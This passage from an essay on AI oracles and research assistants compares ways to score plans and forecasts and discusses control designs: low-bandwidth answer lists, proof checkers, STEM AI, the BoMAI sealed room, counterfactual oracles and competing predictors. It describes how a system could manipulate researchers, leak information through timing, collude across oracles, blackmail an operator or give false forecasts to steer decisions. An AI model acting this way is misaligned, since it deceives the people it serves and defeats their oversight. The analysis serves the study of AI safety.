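Ngo granted that a system with more agency would do the task better. But he was asking about the first system able to do a task very well, and a chess program can do that with no information about the world beyond chess, such as the fact that Madrid exists. He hoped the same would be true of some valuable scientific work, because evolution shaped people for gaining power much more than for science. A machine could then surpass us at science while remaining relatively bad at gaining power.

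A different objection is that nobody can write a complete long research plan in advance. If a programme consists of ten experiments with three possible results each, the plan has to cover 59,049 sequences of results, and surprising results may require new ideas. One commenter argued that an oracle asked for such a plan will either fail, give a plan that relies on another intelligent system to make decisions along the way, or ask for each new result and advise only on the next step. Calling the system an oracle then gives little reassurance, because safety depends on whatever makes the decisions as the results arrive.

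In research, that could be the researchers. The enzyme group already decides what to do after each eight-day test. If the group comes to rely on the assistant for every such decision, the commenter's objection applies to the assistant.

### Two ways to score a plan

Yudkowsky's question about the criterion has at least two answers. A system can score a plan by what would happen if people carried it out (its if-run score) or by what will happen if people see it (its if-shown score). The if-shown score also depends on whether people decide to carry out the plan.

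Suppose the enzyme assistant is choosing between two protocols for a group of laboratories. Protocol A works 70% of the time, but only 40% of laboratories would run it because it is tedious. Protocol B works 50% of the time, and 90% of laboratories would run it. If a laboratory that rejects the protocol achieves nothing, the if-shown score is the chance that a laboratory runs the protocol multiplied by the chance that the protocol works.

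| Protocol | Works if run | Laboratories that would run it | If-run score | If-shown score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| A, described more persuasively | 70% | 70% | 70% | 49% |

A has a higher if-run score than B but a lower if-shown score. The last row adds a version of A with the same steps but a more attractive description. Its if-run score is unchanged because the description doesn't affect the enzyme. Its if-shown score rises from 28% to 49%, which is higher than B's, and it would rise just as much if the new description were false.

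In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested comparing how much reward a system gains by learning about people with how much it gains by getting better at its task. For the original version of A, raising the success rate by 10 points adds 4 points to the if-shown score, while raising acceptance by 10 points adds 7. A system trained on this score would gain more from studying its readers than from studying the protein. Under the if-run score, it would gain nothing from studying its readers.

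Yudkowsky answered that abilities can develop without being directly rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for toolmaking and outwitting rivals, not for building nuclear power plants, yet the resulting brains could also do nuclear physics. So an assistant trained on if-run scores might still become good at predicting researchers, even though the score gives it no reason to use that ability on them.

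Ngo also asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing molecular machines would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its thinking on how to kill its operators. He said the share would have to be so small that the system could never finish working out how. This may be right for a system that powerful, but an enzyme assistant that spent 1% of its effort on making its proposals attractive would probably do less damage than a human colleague who promotes their own ideas enthusiastically.

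Taking acceptance into account isn't always manipulative. A doctor may reasonably recommend a slightly weaker drug if patients are much more likely to keep taking it. If the laboratories want as many working enzymes as possible in total, B is the better protocol to publish. The assistant can give them this benefit without an if-shown score by reporting that A works more often but takes more effort, and letting them choose.

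The two scores are also harder to separate in long projects. An eight-day test is short, so a group that starts it will almost certainly finish. In a two-year programme, people leave, and the director may lose patience. If developers score the programme by how often it succeeds once a group has started, they reward steps that keep the staff committed, including flattering progress reports. To avoid this, they would have to score it as though the group were certain to finish, and accept that some recommended programmes will be too dull for anyone to finish.

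### Who chooses the words?

The if-run score selects a protocol but not the sentences that describe it. Yudkowsky raised a related problem in a 2012 reply to Karnofsky, who had treated his tool's summary for the user as a fairly simple display. Yudkowsky thought that for a very capable planner, the summary would be a difficult problem in its own right. If a user asks a chess computer why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user may have no way to check that the protein will do what the planner predicts.

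Developers would probably respond by requiring explanations that users can understand. The program would then need a model of the user and a way to score explanations, and the obvious scores have flaws. If the score rewards accurate beliefs in the user, a true statement that does harm can score well, as in the earlier example of the despairing patient. If it rewards good outcomes, a useful falsehood may score higher than the truth. Yudkowsky thought the English phrase "just make suggestions" hid these choices, which somebody would have to make in mathematics. He didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

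The enzyme group can avoid most of this with a fixed form that gives the mutation, the temperature and the predicted activity. But a form helps less when the reasons for a proposal are hard to explain, and then the developers need some way to score the explanation. Yudkowsky also said he had thought a lot about what people gain by having a human approve each suggestion, and hadn't got far in stating it precisely.

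### Do the outputs depend on the readers?

Some people conclude from these arguments that an oracle is either something people ignore or as much an agent as any other system. This claim came up in 2025 in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that introduced Scientist AI. One participant replied that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. If people respond differently, an agent has to change its outputs to cause the same outcomes. An oracle selects its answers by something like truth, so its answers stay the same however people respond, even though the outcomes change.

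Suppose a laboratory's director distrusts the assistant and always runs whichever of the two protocols it doesn't recommend. An assistant that uses the if-run score still recommends A, so the laboratory runs B and succeeds 50% of the time. An assistant that uses the if-shown score and accounts for this recommends B, because the laboratory will then run A and succeed 70% of the time.

In both cases the laboratory acts on the output, but only one of the assistants adjusts its output to bring about a particular outcome, so the claim that there is no middle ground is false. Self-fulfilling predictions, which the participant set aside, are an exception. When more than one forecast would come true if made, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the assistant gives.

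The same test helps with an old dispute about chess programs. An essay called *ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a program that can win however its opponent moves is in effect steering towards checkmate, as though it had that goal. *Chess bots do not have goals* objects that such a program doesn't bait weak opponents into mistakes or look for more games to win. Both observations are correct. The program's moves depend on the position but not on its opponent's character. An assistant could likewise be very good at dealing with a difficult enzyme without taking any account of a director's character.

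A laboratory could try this test on a real assistant by asking for the same recommendation several times and describing different readers each time, such as a group that loves proline swaps and one that never runs them. If the recommendation changed, the assistant might be choosing what its readers would accept. But it might also have inferred that the second group had a good reason to avoid proline or wanted other options. The laboratory would therefore have to say that the preference was only a matter of taste and that it wanted the best protocol regardless. A capable system might also recognise the test and behave differently.

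Giving the same recommendation every time is also weak evidence of goal-directedness. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of noughts and crosses. One searches for the best move, while the other looks up each position in a table. They play identically until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The searching player then adapts, while the other keeps playing moves that were good under the old rules.

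An assistant trained on researchers' approval could be like the table. It may have learned to write confidently because earlier readers liked that, and may keep doing so when told that its new readers don't. The test would find no dependence on the current readers, even though training had selected the confident tone for its effect on earlier ones. Yudkowsky made a similar point about cats in the 2021 debate. When a cat catches a mouse, many parts of its brain may not be searching for anything, but they work together to catch it because past successes and failures adjusted them.

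To find out whether this has happened, developers would need to know whether training with different raters would have led to different outputs. They could train two copies with raters who agree on the facts but have different tastes, then compare the proposals. This would be expensive for a large model, but it would test for selection that questioning the finished system can miss.

A commenter on *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* pointed out that a system that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody relabels its classifications as moves, so the label is little help in deciding whether a system is an agent. Another commenter answered that the risk of creating a dangerous agent depends on how much the training rewards outcomes, how long those outcomes take, and how much of the world lies between the system's output and the outcome. Training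 on a company's share price over several years would carry a high risk, while training on an objective that depends only on the output, and not on what it causes, would carry a low risk.

### When people use the output directly

The test can't distinguish the two assistants in a laboratory that always runs whatever they recommend. Both print A, the laboratory runs A, and the outcomes are identical. Another participant in the 2025 discussion raised a similar case. The participant thought it would probably be fine if people connected an oracle's answers to the world by some random process, but that many people want to use the answers in the most obvious way. They will ask what code to put into a robot and then put it in. Even an oracle trained only for truth might then push the world towards some outcome.

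This is the best reply to the claim that a truthful oracle is safe, and it is stronger for code than for a protocol. A protocol for an eight-day test is a fixed list of steps, and a person watches the results. A program keeps selecting actions after its reader has finished reading it, and may respond to events she never considered. If the program pursues a goal, it is an agent even if the oracle that wrote it is not. Perhaps the oracle truthfully answered that the program would work, and nobody asked what else it would do.

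People can also turn an oracle into part of an agent by asking it repeatedly, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges about Scientist AI. If a user asks how to achieve a goal, follows the answer, reports what happened and asks again, the user and the system pursue the goal together. The participant who had defended oracles agreed that such a loop could easily produce dangerous agency, but thought a system that only prints a plan was much less worrying. Another participant thought this was plausible but not certain.

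The enzyme group is in this kind of loop whenever it reports an eight-day result and asks what to try next. The group finds the loop useful because it adapts when a variant falls apart. If the assistant uses the if-run score for each suggestion, the loop doesn't adapt in the same way when a researcher refuses a suggestion. She can run something else or stop asking, and the score doesn't favour an answer that would change her mind.

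Soares doubted that very powerful plans would keep this separation. A plan that reliably reaches a distant goal has to correct for almost any disturbance, including a person who tries to stop it. He thought it unnatural to ask for a plan that overcomes every obstacle except that one. His concern is reasonable for a two-year programme whose written steps already say what to do if the director cuts the budget, because those steps make her decision an obstacle to work around. In the eight-day loop, the next suggestion only has to deal with the enzyme, and the director can cut the budget without the assistant having planned for it.

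## What does a narrow output interface limit by itself?

A narrow output interface limits what a system can tell people, but not how much they will do in response. Developers can allow only answers from a short list, accept only computer-checked proofs, keep the system away from subjects that involve people, or shut it in a sealed room. Each restriction removes some ways of influencing researchers. But a system whose objective rewards effects on the world can still pick the remaining output whose effects score best.

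### A short list of allowed answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and earns the highest possible reward if it escapes. At least one message it could write would lead people to release it, so an oracle that is allowed to write anything will write that message. Their "low-bandwidth oracle" has to choose from a list of answers that its developers consider safe, which in the extreme case contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the developers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

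Suppose the enzyme group writes a list of 1,024 experiments and the assistant returns the number of one of them. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, this answer conveys at most 10 bits of information. It conveys less if the group expected it, and only one bit if the group already thought it 50% likely. Forty answers convey at most 400 bits, but this limit is looser than it sounds. Choosing one of 20 amino acids takes about 4.3 bits, so 400 bits could specify a protein of 92 amino acids, which is longer than human insulin, though nobody would read a series of experiment numbers as a protein sequence by accident.

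The calculation also has to include everything that reaches the reader. If the assistant can choose in which of 60 seconds to reply, the timing adds almost 6 bits to each answer. To prevent this, the developers would need to release every answer after the same delay.

A list does remove persuasive writing. An assistant that returns only a number can't persuade laboratories with a more attractive description, as it could with Protocol A. It also can't explain its choice, so the researcher has no explanation in which she might notice a mistake.

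A narrow output interface limits the information in an answer but not its consequences. If a hospital asks whether to stop a drug trial, the answer is a single bit, and a wrong "yes" could keep a useful drug from patients for years. The size of the consequences depends on what people have decided to do in response to the answer.

The list does limit which actions can follow. Suppose the value of the listed experiments follows a bell curve. A system that always picked the worse of two experiments would typically choose one about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean. If it picked the worst of 1,024, that would grow to about 3.2. A longer list gives both good and bad systems more to choose from. If just one of the 1,024 experiments is dangerous, a system can select it with 10 bits. The protection therefore comes mostly from the people who vet the list. At ten minutes per experiment, vetting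 would take them about 170 hours, far longer than reading one proposal carefully.

Vetting each answer separately isn't enough if answers can combine into a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine developers who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. This is safe if they can verify the first half by itself, because they can then reward the first oracle and shut it down before they start the second. If they can only verify the whole answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous 10-bit message. People who read the whole message might release both oracles, which would then get more reward than they could have by answering honestly.

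A single oracle could do the same if its reward covered a series of answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore call it crucial that the reward depends only on the next answer. Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't restrict its objective in this way.

An oracle limited to one answer at a time can still give a self-fulfilling answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it. They prefer questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had said nothing.

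If an oracle chose which research project to fund, the laboratory would see how that project turned out but have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a second, randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for how much better its own choice does. Both projects then have money, so funding alone can't make the oracle's choice look better. Extra enthusiasm from staff who know which project the oracle picked still could, so it would help not to tell them.

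An oracle that earns its reward in this way is still an agent. It just has very few answers to pick from.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A machine-checked proof can be as long as its author likes, but a program accepts it only if each step follows from what came before, regardless of how confident it sounds. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes both the theorem and the proof for the program to check.

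Checking the proof with a program is a strong defence against the convincing wrong answers that Wen and colleagues produced, because nobody has to be persuaded that the proof is correct. But the defence depends on the quality of the checking program. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) treats such programs as oracles for a single domain and warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in them to manipulate the user.

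The program also checks only the formal statement, so a person still has to compare that statement with what the paper claims in words. Mathematicians learn nothing from a valid proof if the theorem's assumptions can never all hold at once. For the enzyme group, a proof might establish that a certain order of tests finds the best variant soonest, given some assumptions about measurement error. The group would still have to check in the laboratory whether its measurements satisfy those assumptions.

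OpenAI has published mathematics both with and without complete formal checking. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* appeared in August 2026. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each of the ten results came with a formal proof that a machine can recheck. A model generated the arguments, and OpenAI's staff helped prepare the papers and took responsibility for their correctness.

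On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts at once, most of them far less carefully prepared. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

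In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced Lean versions of "many" of the proofs and promised more as it obtained them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's repository, that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

Mathematicians found errors in OpenAI's manuscripts within a day of their release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Proof checkers catch this kind of mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI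 solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

Without a formal proof, readers have to rely on the text, and some of it is very hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. She also asked ChatGPT about one of the best-known results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That answer doesn't settle whether the result is correct, since a language model can be wrong about a correct proof, but a non-specialist might have little else to go on.

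A formal proof would settle whether these results are correct, but not whether they are worth anyone's time. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 of those results have no formal proof. At a week each, one mathematician would need more than four years to check them. OpenAI also plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding major results by AI systems, which will draw more people to the problems the model happened to solve.

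It isn't clear who chose the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, because those questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. The mathematicians suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model influenced which questions their field now studies as well as how to answer them. This would be steering only if something selected the questions for their effect on mathematicians, and no published evidence suggests that.

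People also choose what to publish. OpenAI gave statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, but Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Mathematicians could learn from those failures where the model is weak, and perhaps which problems they still need to work on themselves.

A laboratory could restrict the output further by running the checker on a proof, reporting whether it passed, and deleting the text. This would be close to Arbital's oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof. It would remove any effect the proof's wording might have on a reader, but if the proof passed, mathematicians would learn that the theorem is true without learning why.

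### Keeping people out of the subject matter

Developers could also filter a system's output to allow only subjects such as chemistry. A system that understood its readers could still steer them through what it chose to say about those subjects, so some researchers have proposed restricting what the system knows.

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a proposal of this kind called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't processing information about anything else.

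In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant had argued more broadly that the field should put more effort into advanced AI that works well without models of people. In much safety research, by contrast, researchers try to have a system learn human values from what people say, do or approve of, because those values are hard to specify.

People are left out of the training data because deliberate manipulation requires some knowledge of its target. An enzyme model trained only on protein sequences and measured activities can't infer that the laboratory's director hates tedious protocols. AlphaFold is a real system of roughly this kind. A researcher's approval is also better evidence when the system has no information about her. If she likes a proposal from a system trained on her preferences, she can't easily tell whether the proposal is good or just suits her.

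One objection is that a system needs some model of the laboratory to make useful proposals. A system that didn't know what a laboratory can buy would often suggest materials that are hard to get, as Robin did, and would sometimes propose an experiment that nobody could run.

For a small experiment, this objection isn't very serious. The group can give the assistant a list of its instruments, its budget and the number of days available, which shows what the group can do without revealing what would persuade it. People can also fix an impractical proposal, as FutureHouse's scientists did with their beads.

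In a two-year programme, though, what the laboratory can do depends more on what people will do. The programme might need a student who stays to the end, a supplier who delivers on time and a funder who accepts slow progress. A plan that ignored these people would be poor, and a plan to rid the world of plastic waste that ignored how people respond would be nearly worthless. A system without models of people is therefore most useful for problems like the enzyme, where the search for a good answer is already least likely to produce a plan that works against people.

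Information about people is also hard to keep out of the training data. Scientific papers contain arguments meant to convince reviewers, and even a table of measurements reflects which proteins somebody thought worth measuring. A capable system might infer a fair amount about its readers from this data.

Training a system on researchers' approval also selects outputs for how researchers react to them. The inspection that Hubinger proposed might find no thoughts about people in such a system, because this selection happens during training. To avoid the problem, STEM AI would need a reward that doesn't depend on people's impressions, such as the result of a calculation.

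A strict ban on models of people would rule out some of the closest human supervision, because a system gets information about the people who supervise and correct its reasoning. That supervision might have made the system safer than the ban does.

### A sealed room

Physical isolation is the most literal way to restrict an output interface. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a sealed room for a system they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). "Unambitious" here means, among other things, that the system doesn't seek power in the outside world.

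BoMAI runs on a disconnected computer in a room with one human operator and one door. At each step it prints a short text on a screen. The operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. When he wants to leave, he presses a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. BoMAI gets zero reward for any steps that remain. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it and the door locks again.

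The argument for safety has four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its outputs only to maximise reward in the current episode.
2. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given every reward for that episode.
4. So no change in the outside world can increase the reward that BoMAI is trying to maximise.

The first step concerns the objective and the second concerns the room. The conclusion needs both.

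Suppose an episode has ten steps, and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. BoMAI could instead use part of the episode to persuade the operator to make a change outside that would guarantee it full reward in later episodes. This would reduce its reward in the current episode to 5, so a system that counts only the current episode's reward does the honest work.

With the same room but an objective that covers 100 episodes, honest work earns a total of 600. Persuading the operator earns 5 in the first episode and 10 in each of the other 99, for a total of 995. The room delays the higher reward by one episode, but the operator still leaves and carries out the plan.

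The episodic objective doesn't work without the room either. If the computer had an internet connection, the system might be able to pay somebody to interfere with its reward before the episode ended.

| | Only this episode's reward counts | Later rewards count too |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed room | Outside effects come too late to earn reward | The operator's actions after leaving can raise later rewards |
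| Internet connection | Outside effects can earn reward before the episode ends | Outside effects can earn reward now or later |

In practice, the upper left cell also depends on what BoMAI believes. The operator gives the rewards before he leaves, but the computer keeps them in memory. BoMAI might believe that its reward is the number in memory, and that somebody could change this number after the episode. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into arranging the change. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, all of BoMAI's experience fits this belief as well as it fits the correct one.

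Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model in which the outside world is frozen until the door opens should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside. If every extra unit of memory halves a model's initial weight, a model that needs 20 more units starts with about a millionth of the weight. They prove that, with a severe enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will very probably settle on models in which outside events can't affect the current episode's reward.

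The proof assumes that the dangerous models need more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The evidence for this is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that, among the better programs on a public leaderboard for simple control tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

The guarantee also applies only eventually, with no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. No one could run BoMAI either, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of possible models. A later version of the work, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), reaches the same conclusion and still describes the design as impractical.

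BoMAI can try to influence the operator inside the room without restriction. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it has an incentive to give a convincing solution, and to give a correct one only to the extent that the operator can tell the two apart. They think people can tolerate and learn from accepting a convincing but wrong solution, because a system with no goals outside the room isn't trying to cause a catastrophe. For instance, a team could ask BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument that a new proposal will fail, which would help them judge later proposals.

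"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes seriously the risk that BoMAI, the boxed AI it proposes, could blackmail its operator. BoMAI could threaten damage outside the box unless the operator gave it a high reward, and since it is indifferent to the outside world, it would have no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. The paper answers that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves the room. This works if he recognises the threat. It doesn't help with a harmful proposal that looks like good advice, and ignoring the advice would defeat the purpose of asking for it.

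The room also creates a difficulty for experimental research. The enzyme group would spend eight days testing a proposal outside the room, after the rewards for that episode were final. The operator can report the result in the next episode, where it may improve BoMAI's model of the world, but he can't use it to reward the earlier proposal. He has to reward a proposal for how good it looks before anyone tests it, and selecting for approval in this way favours overrated ideas.

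The group could move the heating block into the room and lock the operator in for eight days. More practically, he could bring in the results of old experiments and reward BoMAI for predicting them correctly, or reward it for proofs that pass a checker on the same computer. He would still have only his own judgement for evaluating untested proposals.

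## Can an objective make the assistant indifferent to what researchers do?

Developers can choose an objective under which an assistant gains nothing from how researchers react to its answers. This removes the reward for steering researchers, even if the answers reach the outside world. But the answers would still influence research, and training can leave a system with goals that the objective never rewarded.

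### Finding the incentive in a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to look for such a reward by drawing the system and its surroundings. Each node is a quantity, such as the system's decision or its reward, and each arrow is a cause. The system has an incentive to influence a quantity if controlling it would raise the system's expected reward. This can happen only if a chain of arrows leads from the quantity to the reward after the analyst has deleted any arrow that brings the system information it can't use. Such a chain makes an incentive possible, but whether there is one depends on the actual probabilities and rewards.

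In the diagram of a question-answering system, an arrow leads from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and act on it. Another arrow leads from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct. In the funding example, the predictor's forecast affects the laboratory's decision, which affects the project's result and therefore the predictor's score.

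A system has a reason to influence the world if its reward depends on what happens there, and it has the means if its answers affect what happens. Steering the world requires both, so removing either one each time the system answers is enough to prevent it. The counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, does this with a biased coin. If the coin lands heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the truth and gives a reward of 1 or −1.

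The oracle must not be able to predict how the coin will land, since any answer earns zero after heads. If tails comes up 5% of the time, an answer's expected reward is 0.05 times what it would earn unread, plus 0.95 times zero. The answer that maximises this is the one that would earn the most if nobody ever read the oracle's answers.

This has serious drawbacks for research. Out of 100 funding questions, only about five would produce a reward, and the laboratory would have to decide on those five projects without a forecast. If each project took two years, the oracle would learn very slowly.

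The diagram also covers only a single answer. If the oracle's reward added up over many questions, an answer that people read in January could make an unread question in March easier. That would restore the causal path from answer to reward, so the reward for each answer must exclude reward from later questions, as Armstrong and O'Rorke required for their short lists. And the diagram shows only the causal paths that somebody thought to draw, so it could miss the one created when a curious employee looks at the unread answers.

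### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if its answer were deleted or had no effect. He makes this objection to two later proposals, but it applies equally to the counterfactual oracle. Once somebody has read the answer, the assumption behind it is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer describes a different situation from the one the reader is in.

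In the contamination example, a technician who hears no forecast uses her usual procedure, and half the batches go bad. A counterfactual oracle's best answer is therefore 50%. When she reads it, she switches to the cleaner procedure, and the chance of contamination falls to 5%. The forecast is off by 45 percentage points, but it is what she needed to know, because it describes what would happen if she kept her usual procedure.

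The enzyme group would fare worse. If the laboratory doesn't fund projects without a forecast, the oracle's best answer is 2%. The director may take this for a fact about the enzyme and refuse the money. A predictor minimising its loss would give the same number, although here the number wasn't selected for its effect. Heitzig's objection is therefore strongest when readers don't know which world the forecast describes. A label such as "if you carry on as you would have without me" would help, but it would be simpler to ask about each decision separately.

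### Forecasts for each decision

A conditional forecast gives one probability for each decision the reader might make. An honest forecast for the enzyme project is 60% if the laboratory funds the work and 2% if it doesn't, so the director can see how much depends on her decision. For the contamination question, which had no correct single answer, the correct conditional forecast is 50% with the usual procedure and 5% with the cleaner one.

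Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that if all we know is the causal diagram, a correct forecast conditional on a decision is guaranteed to exist only when the decision separates the forecast from the outcome. This means that once we know the decision, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. The funding decision might not meet this condition. If a gloomy forecast also discourages the researchers who do the work, the chance of success depends on the forecast even after the money arrives. The laboratory could show the forecast only to the director, or ask for a forecast that is also conditional on morale.

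Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, a predictor may do better by giving a false one, because only the forecast for the branch that occurs is tested. Suppose it reports 10% if the project is funded and 2% if not. The laboratory's funding threshold is 30%, so it declines to fund the project. The false 10% is then never tested, and the correct 2% gives an expected quadratic loss of 0.0196. An honest forecast would have led the laboratory to fund the project, with an expected loss of 0.24.

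This is worse than the original problem in that the 10% forecast is false, whereas the single forecast of 2% was true once announced. The predictor's record still looks excellent because it contains only the branches that happened.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single predictor's forecasts lead her to the option that is actually best. A rule that favours some outcomes over others could avoid this, but then somebody has to specify which outcomes are good.

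Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for decision makers who may react to a forecast in any way. Under ordinary scoring rules, some reactions reward a false forecast, even about the branch that happens. Suppose a laboratory funds a project only if its chance of getting done without funding is below 5%, on the reasoning that other projects will get done anyway. If the predictor honestly reports 2%, the laboratory funds the project and the predictor's expected loss is 0.24. If the predictor reports 5% instead, the laboratory leaves the project to a student, who has only a 2% chance of finishing it. The expected loss is then 0.0205, of which 0.0009 comes from the error in the forecast and 0.0196 from the remaining uncertainty.

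### Repairing the score

One repair, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, is to make every decision partly random. The laboratory goes against its judgement in, say, one case in twenty, and divides the loss by the probability of the decision it made. A decision with a 5% chance counts twenty times as much when it happens, so on average both branches count equally, whatever the predictor reports. An honest predictor's expected loss is 0.24 + 0.0196 = 0.2596. If it reports 10% for the funded branch, the expected loss on that branch rises from 0.24 to 0.49, and the total rises to 0.5096.

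The laboratory would have to fund some projects it believes are hopeless and reject some it believes in. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to that, and may not know the exact probabilities behind their decisions. If the laboratory chose at random less often, it would make fewer of these decisions, but it would need more data to learn anything from the random choices.

Another fix is to reward the predictor according to how well things turn out for the laboratory. Suppose a success is worth 1 and funding costs 0.28. The project is then worth 0.32 on average with funding and 0.02 without it, so a predictor that talks the laboratory out of funding it loses 0.30. This reward gives the predictor no reason to predict 60% rather than 90%, since the laboratory funds the project after either prediction. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, and keep it smaller than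 0.30 so that the predictor can never gain by causing the wrong decision.

This works in the example, but the predictor is no longer indifferent, because it now does better when the project succeeds or when the laboratory believes it has succeeded. Somebody also has to assign a number to everything the laboratory cares about. If a lenient assay produces that number, a system with this objective gains from recommending the assay.

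Boeken and colleagues' other proposal keeps the predictor indifferent. In expected quadratic loss, only the term for the outcome's uncertainty rewards the predictor for making the world easier to predict, so they subtract an estimate of it. If a share s of n similar cases succeeds after a forecast of p, the corrected loss is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the forecast's squared error, so a correct forecast has an expected score of zero whether the question is hard or easy.

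The correction needs at least two comparable cases for each decision that occurs. The technician could supply these with a week's batches of cultures, but a two-year enzyme project happens only once. The correction also doesn't penalize the false 10% forecast. If that forecast stops the project, only the unfunded branch counts. The forecast is correct in that branch, so its expected score is zero, the same as for an honest forecast. The predictor therefore has no incentive either to mislead the laboratory or to be honest with it.

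### Predictors that compete

Hudson removes the incentive by scoring two or more predictors against each other. Each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. If a decision makes the outcome easier to predict, it helps every predictor equally and the benefit cancels.

Suppose two predictors advise on the enzyme project, and the laboratory follows the more favourable forecast for each decision. If both report 60%, the laboratory funds the project, each predictor has an expected loss of 0.24, and both score zero. If both report 10%, the laboratory refuses, and both again score zero. But either could then switch to 60%, and the laboratory would fund the project. The other predictor's expected loss would be 0.49, so the honest one would gain 0.25. Two predictors that each pursue their own score therefore won't settle on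 the false forecast.

Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. Suppose both predictors report 50% for a project with a 5% chance of success. If one switches to 5%, the laboratory still goes by the other's 50% and funds the project, and the predictor that reported 50% can expect a worse score. Zero-sum scoring doesn't require anyone to tell the predictors which outcomes are good. Hudson proves that it is the only scoring under which the decision maker, in every equilibrium, takes the option she would prefer if she knew the truth.

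Some laboratories wouldn't want to believe the more optimistic forecast every time. With two predictors, such a laboratory can use the average instead, under a standard assumption about its preferences. With more predictors, averaging can fail. If three out of four report 0% for the enzyme project, the average can't exceed 25% whatever the fourth reports, so the fourth can't get the project chosen on its own.

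These proofs assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. If one predictor knows more than another, it can again have an incentive to influence the decision. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success if funded. The better predictor knows this, but its rival believes the chance is 5%. If both forecast honestly, the laboratory refuses to fund the project and both score zero. If the better predictor reports 30% instead, the laboratory funds the project. The better predictor's squared error is then 0.01 and its rival's is 0.0225, so it gains 0.0125 by getting the laboratory to fund a project that its rival understands badly.

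Two predictors can't raise their joint score by colluding, because that score is always zero, so collusion is less of a worry. But colluding doesn't lower the score either. If both had some other reason to stop the project, the scoring wouldn't prevent them from colluding to do so. Two copies of one model might share such a reason, or make the same mistake.

### How Scientist AI would work

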